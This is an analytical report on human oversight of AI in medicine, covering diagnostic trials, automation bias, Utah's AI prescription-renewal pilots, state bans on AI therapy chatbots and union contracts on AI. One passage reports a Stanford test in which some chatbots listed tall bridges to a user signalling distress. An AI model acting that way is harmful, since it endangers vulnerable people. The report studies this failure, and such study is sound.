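The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, AI software sorted the mammograms by risk so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the most suspicious.

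Radiologists using the software detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual pairs. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer, according to epocrates. HealthDay (2026) reports that the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, was 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 with the usual pairs, or about 82 women and 93. That difference is small enough to be chance, but the result does show that the new arrangement was not appreciably worse. Earlier results from the same trial showed a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading work, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

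The Swedish radiologists used the software to see where to look hardest, rather than to get a finished answer to approve, and a second human reader still checked the riskiest images. The trial had no group screened by AI alone, so it cannot show how much the radiologists contributed. It also did not include planted errors to test how many they would catch. It did measure whether the whole arrangement finds cancer, which is what matters most to a woman being screened.

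Review can also work well when the reviewer already knows what the output should say. According to *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, clinicians' checks cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor can recognise a wrong word in a note they dictated, but when approving an AI diagnosis they often don't already know what it should say.

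### When the AI scores higher alone

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some doctors access to a language model and left others with conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 participants, doctors with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

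One explanation was that the doctors did not know how to use the model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, therefore built a version that compared its own assessment with the doctor's and pointed out where they disagreed. In a trial with 70 US doctors, they scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% if they consulted the AI after forming their own view, and 85% if they consulted it first. The AI alone scored 87% or 90% (the paper gives both figures), not significantly different from the doctors who used it. *AI Consilium* (2026), which surveys later trials, finds that doctors with AI tend to outperform doctors without it but do not reliably outperform the AI alone.

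The gap was much wider in a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. Its system, MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of clinicians that decides which questions to ask and which tests to order, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). On 304 very difficult published cases, the system diagnosed 83% correctly, while doctors with reference materials diagnosed 36% correctly. On more typical emergency cases the scores were 80% and 47%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The doctors were generalists working alone, whereas a hospital would usually refer the hardest cases to specialists. The study was a simulation, so it did not measure patients' recovery. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that an OpenAI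 model matched and often outperformed doctors in another *Science* paper that year, which included actual emergency-department cases.

In 1,000 cases as hard as Microsoft's, the AI is wrong in 170. If one of those generalists had to sign off on every diagnosis and corrected a fifth of these errors, she would prevent 34. Her review would do net harm if she also overruled more than 34 of the 830 correct diagnoses. Working alone, she would have reached a wrong diagnosis in at least 470 of those 830 cases. She would therefore have to defer to the AI in nearly all of their disagreements and overrule it in the few where she is right, without knowing which those are.

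A doctor's signature may still be useful even if she catches no errors, because it gives the patient someone to sue and the medical board someone to discipline. But a hospital or developer could accept that liability instead, and it seems unfair to make her answer for mistakes she had no realistic chance of spotting.

A better reason to involve the doctor is that she may know something the AI doesn't, such as that the patient has stopped taking a drug still listed in the record or can't afford the recommended treatment. Microsoft's simulation could not test this, because the doctors and the AI used the same case files.

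The evidence on rare diseases goes against the common argument that a human should stay involved in case something unusual comes up, at least when the human is a generalist. MAI-DxO's lead over the doctors was 47 points on the strange cases and 33 on the ordinary ones. Specialists may be different. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that AI suggestions helped less-experienced doctors with rare blood diseases but brought no improvement among specialists. A US medical licence generally covers all of medicine, so a rule that requires approval by "a licensed physician" does not guarantee that the reviewer knows more than the tool about the case.

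### Losing the skill

A reviewer who relies on a machine for long enough may lose the ability to check it. Budzyń and colleagues studied this in 2025 among doctors who use colonoscopies to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Many trials had shown that doctors find more adenomas with AI help, according to the ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. Budzyń's group looked at 1,443 patients whose colonoscopies did not use AI, some in the three months before their clinics introduced it and the rest in the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of the patients before and 22.4% after, according to Medical Brief.

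The study was not randomised. The clinics may have become busier, or the doctors may have kept the AI for patients who were more likely to have adenomas. The result is worrying but needs repeating, ideally with doctors randomly assigned to periods with and without AI.

The detection rate fell by about a fifth. If a reviewer's catch rate dropped by the same proportion, from 80% to 63%, she would miss seven of the tool's 20 errors instead of four. Checking an AI and spotting an adenoma must draw on some of the same skills, but nobody knows whether the two abilities decline in the same way.

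Trainees could be a bigger problem. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment caught more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the inexperienced ones, and had presumably learned to read mammograms without AI. A trainee who always has a suggested answer on the screen may never become that good. In that case, a sign-off requirement could work well for its first ten years and then weaken as the experienced radiologists retire. Hospitals could prevent this by having staff do some of the work without AI, but they would lose part of the tool's benefit each time.

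### What helps a reviewer catch errors

Time is probably the most basic condition for catching errors. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises research by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about. Doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues spent about 11 minutes on each case. At that pace, 1,000 cases would take more than 180 hours, compared with about 33 hours at two minutes each. An employer who bought the tool to save labour has an obvious reason to prefer the faster pace, and can choose it if the rule requires only a signature.

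Researchers at Dartmouth analysed 146,000 online conversations between patients and their primary-care doctors and concluded that doctors may spend longer correcting AI drafts than they would need to write the replies themselves (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026).

Asking the reviewer to form her own view first is a sensible precaution with mixed evidence behind it. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did slightly better overall, though the difference could be chance, and clearly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI was usually right, so following it usually helped. An independent first reading should matter more when the AI is wrong, but the trial did not deliberately include AI errors. Even when the AI is wrong, a first reading offers limited protection, since the dermatologists who had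 written down the right answer often dropped it when CORA's citations looked convincing.

The AI's opinion also has to be independent of the doctor's. Everett and colleagues instructed their AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the answer influenced it anyway. A hospital that wants two separate opinions should therefore withhold the doctor's answer from the AI until the AI has given its own.

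Reviewers also need to know what kinds of mistake to expect. *For the record* points out that omissions are particularly hard to notice because nothing on the page is wrong. A checklist of what a complete answer should contain might help reviewers catch them. Explanations from the AI are less dependable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that they do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers.

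Another approach is to show the reviewer less of the AI's output. Rajpurkar proposed letting the AI handle the cases in which it is confident and leaving the rest to clinicians, who would see its opinion only when they were unsure. This would concentrate human effort where it is most likely to help, but the AI's confident mistakes would reach patients unchecked. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that hiding the AI's uncertain answers reduced the harm from automation bias but led people to miss more true cases.

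Finally, reviewers need feedback, because they cannot rely on their own sense of certainty. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one, but their confidence did not track the AI's accuracy. Reviewers learn slowly from ordinary work. In the invented example, a doctor who reviews 1,000 of the tool's cases a year encounters 20 errors. If she catches 14, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 50% to nearly 90%, and she cannot work out even that range unless somebody tells her about the six she missed. A hospital could estimate her catch rate faster by doing what the experimenters did, planting known errors among her cases and showing her the results afterwards. None of these trials followed reviewers for long enough to show whether such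 feedback would make them better at catching errors.

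## AI in medicine and mental health: current deployments

Utah is running a trial in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions for long-term drugs. The trial tests whether doctors can safely stop checking the system's decisions once they have agreed with enough of them. Utah's medical board asked the state to stop the trial, but the state refused. In mental health, by contrast, other states have banned AI therapy.

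### The Doctronic agreement

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) introduced the pilot on 6 January 2026 as the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI legally take part in prescription renewal decisions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) had already been signed on 23 and 24 October 2025, despite its title, and Deseret News (2026) reported that the programme went live in December.

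The office that runs Utah's regulatory sandbox negotiated the agreement but can't waive a rule alone, so the head of the state's licensing division also signed. For 12 months, the division agreed not to treat Doctronic's renewals as unlicensed practice. Patients kept their right to sue, and the office can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

The division also agreed not to discipline the doctor whose name appears on each prescription for relying on the AI, provided she only lends her name and never deals with the patient directly. The office now tells the public that the licensing standards for clinicians are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the agreement. A patient could still sue the doctor, but the agreement greatly weakens the threat to her licence that is supposed to make her signature meaningful.

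A patient who wants a renewal through Doctronic's AI system first proves her identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks a national database of dispensed prescriptions for a newer dose or schedule. It then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If the answers fit the clinical guidelines, it can renew the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it refers the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI and can send it to one of Doctronic's doctors, and the patient can ask for a doctor at any point. Patients pay $4 per renewal, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a commentary by the law firm Dinsmore.

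The original agreement reduced the doctors' role in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Doctronic has to report how often its doctors agree with the AI, but the agreement it operates under set no minimum rate for moving from one phase to the next.

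The list of about 190 drugs excludes controlled substances and injections. Many of the drugs are mild, such as vitamin D and antihistamines, but the list also included the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat.

The argument for the pilot is that people fall ill when they run out of medicine. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle says that failure to take medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from friction in getting a prescription. His examples of friction include being unable to afford the drug, which a quicker renewal would do little to fix. Still, preventing even a small fraction of those deaths would save many lives.

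Doctronic's evidence before launch was about urgent care rather than prescription renewals. Its proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations by video or phone, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The company's co-founders co-wrote the study. An urgent-care visit usually concerns a new complaint, while the risk in a renewal is an unnoticed change since the last prescription.

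### The medical board's letter

In its proposal, which forms part of the agreement, Doctronic said that the pilot would give the state medical board a chance to learn and that the board would see the benchmark results. But according to the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), its members learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Their letter of 20 April asked the state to suspend the programme immediately "pending further discussion". Eleven of the 14 board members signed it (eight doctors and three physician assistants).

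Most of the letter is about clinical risk. The board argued that every refill requires someone to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary, and check for side effects and new drug interactions. A patient who keeps renewing without that assessment could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The board also accused the state, without offering evidence, of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override patient safety.

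The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day, saying that a doctor was still approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. It denied any financial interest and said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. It also invited the board to look at the data and comment on future proposals.

This was a good reason not to stop phase one, but it did not address the board's worry about what would happen once doctors no longer reviewed each renewal first, which was the purpose of the pilot.

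A footnote in the reply warned the board that letters of this kind "may only come out of public meetings". This has no bearing on whether the renewals were safe. Asking for openness is fair, since residents should be able to see how a public board reaches its recommendations, but the state itself had signed the agreement more than two months before announcing it.

Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the board, said to the Associated Press that officials had in effect told the board that the pilot was going ahead and its members had no say (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, carried by ABC News, 2026). The same report describes the programme's overseers as five AI specialists, none of them a doctor. The state had consulted doctors, but it had chosen them itself and none of them could stop the pilot.

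### The first results

In May, the state published figures for the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor reviewed the cases where the first disagreed, and at least one of the two agreed with 97% of the recommendations. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and the rest overly cautious.

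The table applies these percentages to 1,000 requests.

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first doctor agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| AI referred the case, doctor thought this appropriate | 193 |
| AI referred the case, doctor thought this overly cautious | 87 |

According to TechTarget, the doctors who disagreed with the AI wanted more information, such as laboratory results, so a disagreement does not mean that the AI would have hurt someone. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rated none of the early disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk" and recorded no serious safety incidents.

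The 97% figure is inflated because a second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had objected, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. If a second doctor had also reviewed the 655 renewals the first agreed with, and objected to 9% of them, the same rate as the first, both doctors would have approved only 596 of the 720 recommendations, or 83%. The true figure might be higher than 83%, since the second doctors seem to have been more lenient, but the published data are not enough to confirm this.

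All of these reviewers worked for Doctronic. They may have been honest, but the company needs high agreement to move to the next phase. Experiments on automation bias also suggest that even independent doctors would miss some of the AI's mistakes. The state has started an independent review, which should be more reliable than the company's figures if its reviewers judge each case before seeing the AI's recommendation.

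The sample was also small, and serious errors in renewals are probably rare. If one in 1,000 of the AI's recommendations were seriously dangerous, there would be a 78% chance that a run of 250 contained none, and a 29% chance that the 1,250 cases planned for the first two phases contained none. A clean record at this stage would therefore rule out a very bad system, but it would not show that the AI is as safe as a doctor.

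People other than ordinary patients will also use the system, and outside testers who tried to misuse it found possible weaknesses. The office concluded that the safeguards greatly reduce the danger to typical users and that hard limits stop the system from dispensing controlled drugs.

Three months in, the office said it had no robust evidence of benefits because it had put off most of those measurements until later phases. It had heard anecdotes about round-the-clock service and help in several languages. Pavelle says repeat use is "off the charts", which suggests that patients find the service convenient. To learn whether it keeps them healthier, the state would have to compare the share who go without their medicine with the share among similar patients who renew in the usual way.

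Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one after seven months. A doctor had approved every renewal up to that point, although the state had announced "the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills". The pilot had therefore tested the AI only as a doctor's assistant. The first term ran out in October 2026, and the office has to decide whether to extend it.

### What the state changed

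The board failed to get the pilot suspended, but its terms became stricter over the following months. Two weeks after refusing to suspend it, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined one of the critics' main objections, that Doctronic can see which drugs a patient has collected but not the patient's medical record. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that the missing information includes laboratory results, blood pressure and notes of a recent hospital stay.

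The memorandum's defence is that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. In many clinics, a covering doctor works through a queue of requests and reviews each one only briefly. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. Requiring full records from Doctronic alone would hold it to a standard that several existing services do not meet, and would exclude some of the people the pilot is meant to help, since one survey found that 22% of Utah adults have no primary-care provider.

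This comparison is appropriate because a patient who cannot get an AI renewal will use one of those services or go without. But the memorandum acknowledges that the comparison has limits. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a pharmacist may remember her. The AI has neither advantage, and missing records matter most in long-term illness.

As a compromise, the office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video visit, and record the reason if they declined. The office thought compulsory records would add little safety because Doctronic's drug list already left out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the memorandum itself names kidney tests as relevant to metformin and liver tests as relevant to statins, and the list includes metformin and several statins, which weakens the argument.

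The memorandum also proposed removing flecainide and adding conditions for other risky drugs, citing concerns that members of the medical and pharmacy boards had raised publicly. Before renewing a blood thinner, for example, the system would have to ask about signs of bleeding and planned operations, and send the patient to a doctor if any answer was yes.

The office also found a problem in Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A patient who sued over a stroke after a bad prescription renewal would have faced these terms in court. The office wanted the disclaimer removed and the cap lifted for renewals.

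Several changes have since taken effect, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The list no longer includes flecainide or the headache drug butalbital. Companies in the sandbox may no longer broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and they must carry malpractice insurance for the AI or self-insure. The medical board has set up an AI working group that meets regularly with the office and comments on new proposals.

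The most useful change may be to the rule for leaving phase one. Originally, 250 reviewed prescriptions of any kind were enough, so the system could have qualified to renew blood thinners after doctors had reviewed only vitamins and allergy pills. Now each group of drugs must reach 250 reviewed prescriptions separately. The agreement lists at least nine classes of drugs, so if the groups follow those classes, doctors will check at least 2,250 renewals before the last group leaves phase one. The new rule slows the pilot and still gives doctors only 250 chances to find an error peculiar to blood thinners, but all 250 reviews will be of drugs in that group.

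It is unclear how much of this the board caused. Outside critics, including the consumer group Public Citizen, were also pressing the state. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) argued that renewals often require individual judgement. The office credits board members only for raising concerns about particular drugs. Still, an advisory board with no veto seems to have won better conditions within a few months by objecting in public. The Australian teachers' union sought less than this over machine marking.

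### The five tests in Utah

The board has only a weak financial motive. Doctors often renew prescriptions without seeing the patient, and Doctronic's own proposal describes the work as a cause of burnout. Some practices charge for a visit before renewing, and they could lose that fee to a $4 service. Control over prescribing is a more likely motive. The letter calls renewals "a task reserved for properly licensed medical practitioners", and much of the board's anger is about being left out. But the risks the letter lists are real, and the state later acted on some of the same concerns.

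The letter is weaker on evidence, because it gives no error rate, study or number of reviewed cases that would satisfy the board. The members had some excuse when the state had not yet published any results, but they have less now that the working group can examine the data. It would be valuable for the board to state what standard of evidence it would accept, since the agreement did not set one.

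The board also applies a double standard. If every refill requires a fresh assessment, then doctors who clear a queue of requests between appointments are falling short too. The board licenses those doctors, but its letter does not include any request that they change. That does not make the AI safe, but it does suggest that the board was comparing Doctronic with ideal medical practice rather than with the care patients could actually get instead.

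The board began badly on setting conditions, asking for a complete stop while doctors were still checking every renewal. But it also offered to help find safe ways to use AI, and its members have since worked on the details of new pilots. The last test is how the board would treat the same tool if its own members used it, and there is no indication of this in the letter. Doctronic employs licensed doctors, so this was not simply outsiders competing with the profession.

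The state and the company should also be asked whether they would stop if the results were bad. The office can cancel the pilot at any time, and it has tightened the terms. But its job is to make the sandbox work, it announced the project as groundbreaking before it had any data, and it entered the pilot without saying what level of disagreement would be too high.

Doctronic earns money from each renewal. After doctors judged 31% of the AI's referrals overly cautious, co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Patients would benefit from fewer needless referrals, but a looser system would probably also approve some requests that doctors should review, so the earlier agreement figures would no longer describe the version in use. A fair rule would require each drug group to repeat at least part of phase one after such a change.

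Doctronic was also evasive about federal law. A state sandbox cannot waive the FDA's rules on medical devices, but Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which states govern. They would not tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the FDA for permission. "We try not to get too deep into the weeds on the regulatory side," Oskowitz said. A licensing board would be unlikely to accept that answer from a doctor asked about his own licence.

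### Psychiatric drugs, acne and exercise plans

Utah's agreement with Legion Health is narrower and stricter than the state's other pilot. Legion's AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants, but not benzodiazepines, antipsychotics or controlled substances. It must pass the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or a severe side effect. In a note comparing the two pilots, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to behavioural healthcare.

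Legion's agreement also sets pass marks, which Doctronic's lacked. Doctors must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. Doctronic's rates of 91% and 97% would both fail. The drugs differ, and the two companies may not count agreement in the same way, but it is odd that Doctronic's pilot, which included blood thinners, had no threshold.

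A drawback of strict thresholds is that Legion can reach 98% either by improving its AI or by finding more agreeable reviewers. Planting a few errors in the review queue would show which had happened.

In October 2026 Utah let an AI write initial prescriptions. The company, Nolla Health, treats acne in adults through an app, with prices starting at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The AI looks at photographs of the patient's face and the patient's answers to set questions, then chooses from treatments the company has approved in advance. It can prescribe only creams and other topical drugs. People with severe acne and women who are pregnant or breastfeeding cannot use it.

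Acne is a sensible place to start AI prescribing because the patient can see whether a cream is working, and if it fails, she loses some weeks and perhaps gets a rash. A patient whose heart drug is wrongly renewed may get no warning.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews the results daily. After that, doctors check a weekly sample until the pilot ends in October 2027. But according to the state, two independent doctors approve each prescription in the first stage, and later reviews are weekly and then monthly. The state also requires at least 95% agreement and no missed warning signs before the AI may prescribe alone.

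Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier use. The law professor Sara Gerke raised federal regulatory questions with ASCO AI in Oncology that are also unresolved for Doctronic, including whether Nolla's app is a medical device and whether the FDA had cleared it.

This time the company worked with the medical board before launch. By early October the state had approved two more pilots, but neither had begun. August AI will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design exercise plans for women who need pelvic-floor therapy. The office says outside evaluators will now also vet new proposals.

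### Bans on AI therapy

Utah regulates mental health chatbots under a 2025 law that restricts what they may do with personal information and requires them to disclose that they are AI. The state's AI policy office argues that clear standards also gave companies a defined way to offer these chatbots in Utah.

Illinois banned AI therapy the same year. Under its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, nobody may offer therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but need the client's written consent if it records or transcribes a session. They may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts. The state's licensing department can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

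The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers lobbied for the ban, and the American Psychological Association had urged the Federal Trade Commission to investigate chatbots that pose as therapists. Both groups represent people who sell therapy, so they had an obvious interest in the result. The Illinois law nevertheless does well on one of the five tests, because a licensed therapist who owns a chatbot can't let it treat her clients either. It does badly on evidence, because the ban applies equally to a chatbot that performed well in a large trial and one that was never tested.

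Nevada's law, also from 2025, is aimed more directly at the makers of AI. It bars them from offering a system specifically programmed to provide mental healthcare, or claiming that a system can provide it, and sets penalties of up to $15,000. In a list for November 2026, Ruder counted seven states with bans on AI therapy chatbots.

Neither the Illinois nor the Nevada law clearly covers general chatbots. Illinois exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, and a general assistant is not "specifically programmed" as a therapist in the sense of Nevada's law. The Illinois ban therefore probably does not apply when a person in Chicago tells a general chatbot about her panic attacks, but it does apply to a company that builds a product for panic attacks, with clinicians and crisis procedures. A regulator could argue that the general chatbot's conversations amount to therapy, but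 its makers would have a strong reply as long as they did not call them therapy.

The safety argument for a ban is that a chatbot can sound caring while missing an emergency. In 2025, researchers led from Stanford University tested this by telling chatbots about a lost job and then asking for tall bridges in New York. Some chatbots listed bridges. Newer models may well do better on that prompt, but distressed people rarely phrase things as neatly as researchers do. Someone talking to an app alone at night also has no other clinician to notice that the conversation has gone wrong.

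The argument against a ban is that many people have no therapist. There is also some evidence that a carefully built chatbot helps. In a randomised trial of 210 adults, published by Dartmouth College researchers in March 2025, users of a chatbot called Therabot improved more than people waiting for access to it. Among users diagnosed with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51%. Staff monitored the conversations and could step in, so the trial is much stronger evidence for supervised chatbots than for unsupervised ones. Because it compared Therabot with waiting, the trial is relevant to people who cannot get an appointment, but it does not show how the chatbot compares with seeing a therapist.

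Illinois's law forbids therapy chatbots even when a clinician supervises them. A milder rule could have allowed a purpose-built chatbot if its maker had trial results, kept a clinician on call and was required to report emergencies. Utah's agreement with Legion takes a similar approach for antidepressants.

After Illinois passed its ban, the company behind Ash, a chatbot designed for therapy, blocked users in the state. Whether this protected them depends on what they did next. Some may have found a therapist, and others may have moved to a general chatbot or stopped looking for help. Researchers could survey former users, and compare emergency visits for self-harm in Illinois with those in neighbouring states before and after August 2025. The comparison would reveal only a large effect, because probably only a small share of the people who talk to AI about their mental health use purpose-built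 apps like Ash.

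## Union bargaining over AI

A union can restrict AI at one employer by negotiating terms in a collective agreement, without the kind of law Illinois had to pass to keep AI out of therapy. If the employer breaks those terms, the union can usually take the dispute to an arbitrator, whose decision binds both sides. Printers and dockworkers bargained over machines in much the same way. However, most contracts that mention AI are only a few years old, and few disputes over them have reached a ruling.

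### From notice to veto

The weakest terms leave decisions about using AI to the employer. Harvard University's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would let the university use AI "in its sole discretion". The union could raise concerns at a joint meeting, and Harvard would bargain over the effects on working conditions only as far as federal law requires.

- Notice gives a union time to object. Politico must give its journalists' union 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces an AI tool that would materially affect their duties or could lead to layoffs, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). If the notice never comes, the union can file a grievance, which is a formal complaint that management has broken the contract.
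- Consultation gives workers a say but no vote. The contract between the University of California (2026) and its nurses entitles some of them to take part in the "selection, design, building and validation processes" for new technology. The union can enforce their right to be in the room but can't make the university take their advice.
- A joint committee makes consultation regular. Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026), in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*, describe a task force of five managers and five union representatives at Kaiser Permanente, a large non-profit health system. It can only recommend. But the text of the agreement, from UNAC/UHCP (2026), a union of health professionals, adds that these discussions do not replace the employer's duty to notify local unions and bargain with them.
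- Human review keeps a person between the AI and the public. Pennsylvania has agreed that "human workers oversee, review, and guide" the output of its AI tools, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How more than 3,000 Pennsylvania state government employees are using AI* (2026). A union can easily object if nobody reviewed the output, but it is much harder to prove that somebody reviewed it carelessly.
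- Limits on use rule out particular purposes. The Bank of Ireland has agreed not to use AI in employment decisions, according to Partnership on AI's *How banking sector workers in Ireland won AI protections*. Irish collective agreements are usually not binding in court, so the union depends more on its own strength and on the state's mediators.
- Staffing guarantees protect jobs whatever the machine can do. East Coast dockworkers have one for new port technology. The Bank of Ireland's promise is softer, since it commits the bank to prioritise retraining over layoffs but does not forbid layoffs.
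- A veto lets the union refuse. National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses, says that Mission Hospital in North Carolina may not use AI without the union's approval, according to Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts*. The hospital did not respond to the reporter's questions.

Other parts of a contract can weaken its AI clause. The union for 25,000 University of California nurses announced that their contract guaranteed them "a central role" in choosing and testing new technology, according to National Nurses United. The clause itself lets nurses take part and make recommendations. Another article reserves the university's right to introduce new methods and equipment, and the union can challenge such a decision only if it breaks an express term of the contract. The nurses also agreed not to strike before the contract expires in January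 2030.

Both sides even gave up the right to demand bargaining over matters neither had thought of when they signed. Negotiations for the next contract will start in July 2029. If in 2027 the university buys a kind of AI that nobody foresaw in 2025, the nurses may have to wait two years to bargain over it.

The contract contains one firm commitment, that new technology "shall not be used to replace the Nurse's role in delivery of care". An arbitrator could enforce that against a hospital that replaced its night nurses with a chatbot. It is less clear what the arbitrator would do if a ward went from seven nurses to six and added software, because nurses would still be delivering the care.

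### The Politico case

Politico's journalists have enforced the AI clause in their union contract. In 2024 the company launched Live Summaries, which posted AI-written coverage of political events on its homepage, and Report-Builder, which wrote 500-word policy reports for paying subscribers. Nobody edited the output of either tool. The union filed grievances that August, and in November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract by failing to give notice, bargain or provide human oversight. After months of further talks, the company agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *VICTORY*.

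These details come from the winning side, although Axios also reports that management dismantled the tools. The arbitrator found factual errors in the summaries that Politico had left uncorrected, and "glaring errors" in the reports. The contract required any AI used in newsgathering to meet Politico's ethical standards, so he could judge the software by rules that already applied to reporters. This is a good model for other professions. A hospital contract, for example, could require an AI tool to meet the hospital's existing rules on checking drugs or recording a patient's condition.

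The ruling took 15 months. By then the election that Live Summaries had covered was long over, and Report-Builder seems to have stayed available until the final settlement. A similar delay would be much more serious in a hospital, where a faulty tool could keep injuring patients until the case was decided.

### Nurses

Nurses' unions have been among the most active in bargaining over AI. In October 2024, nurses at 17 hospitals owned by HCA Healthcare ratified contracts with AI safeguards, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses push back on healthcare tech*. In early 2026, a strike in New York City ended with contracts that gave more than 20,000 nurses at 12 hospitals their first AI safeguards, according to NYSNA's *After 41 days historic nurse strike ends*.

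The World Socialist Web Site (2026), which is hostile to the union's leaders, reports that the New York clause allows a nurse who disagrees with an AI recommendation to use her own clinical judgement. It objects that the clause doesn't stop hospitals from using AI to eliminate nursing jobs. That is accurate, though the same contracts also strengthened staffing standards, which may protect some of those jobs indirectly.

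A nurse's right to disagree with software has little effect if the nurse cannot correct it. National Nurses United surveyed its members in early 2024 and received more than 2,300 responses. Among nurses whose hospitals used software to predict complications or the right time for discharge, 40% said they could not change its scores to reflect their own judgement. A contract could require the software to accept corrections and record them, which would also produce data on how often nurses disagree with it.

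Half of the nurses surveyed said their employer used software to estimate how ill each patient was and how many hours of nursing they would need. Of those, 69% said the estimates did not match their own. If the software underestimates by half an hour a day for each of 30 patients, the ward is short of 15 hours of nursing a day, which is more than one 12-hour shift. In this case, patients' safety and nurses' jobs both depend on the software's estimates, so a union defends both together.

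We can't tell from the survey how common these problems are. The union announced the results without giving a response rate or saying how it chose the nurses, and members who were angry about AI had more reason to answer. Some of the figures also rest on few people. About 12% of respondents said that a computer helped write the report they passed to the next shift, and 48% of those, or roughly 130 nurses, said that the reports did not match their own assessment. A mismatch also doesn't establish that the nurse was right. Finding that out would require following the patients to see whether the nurse's or the computer's assessment better predicted what happened to them.

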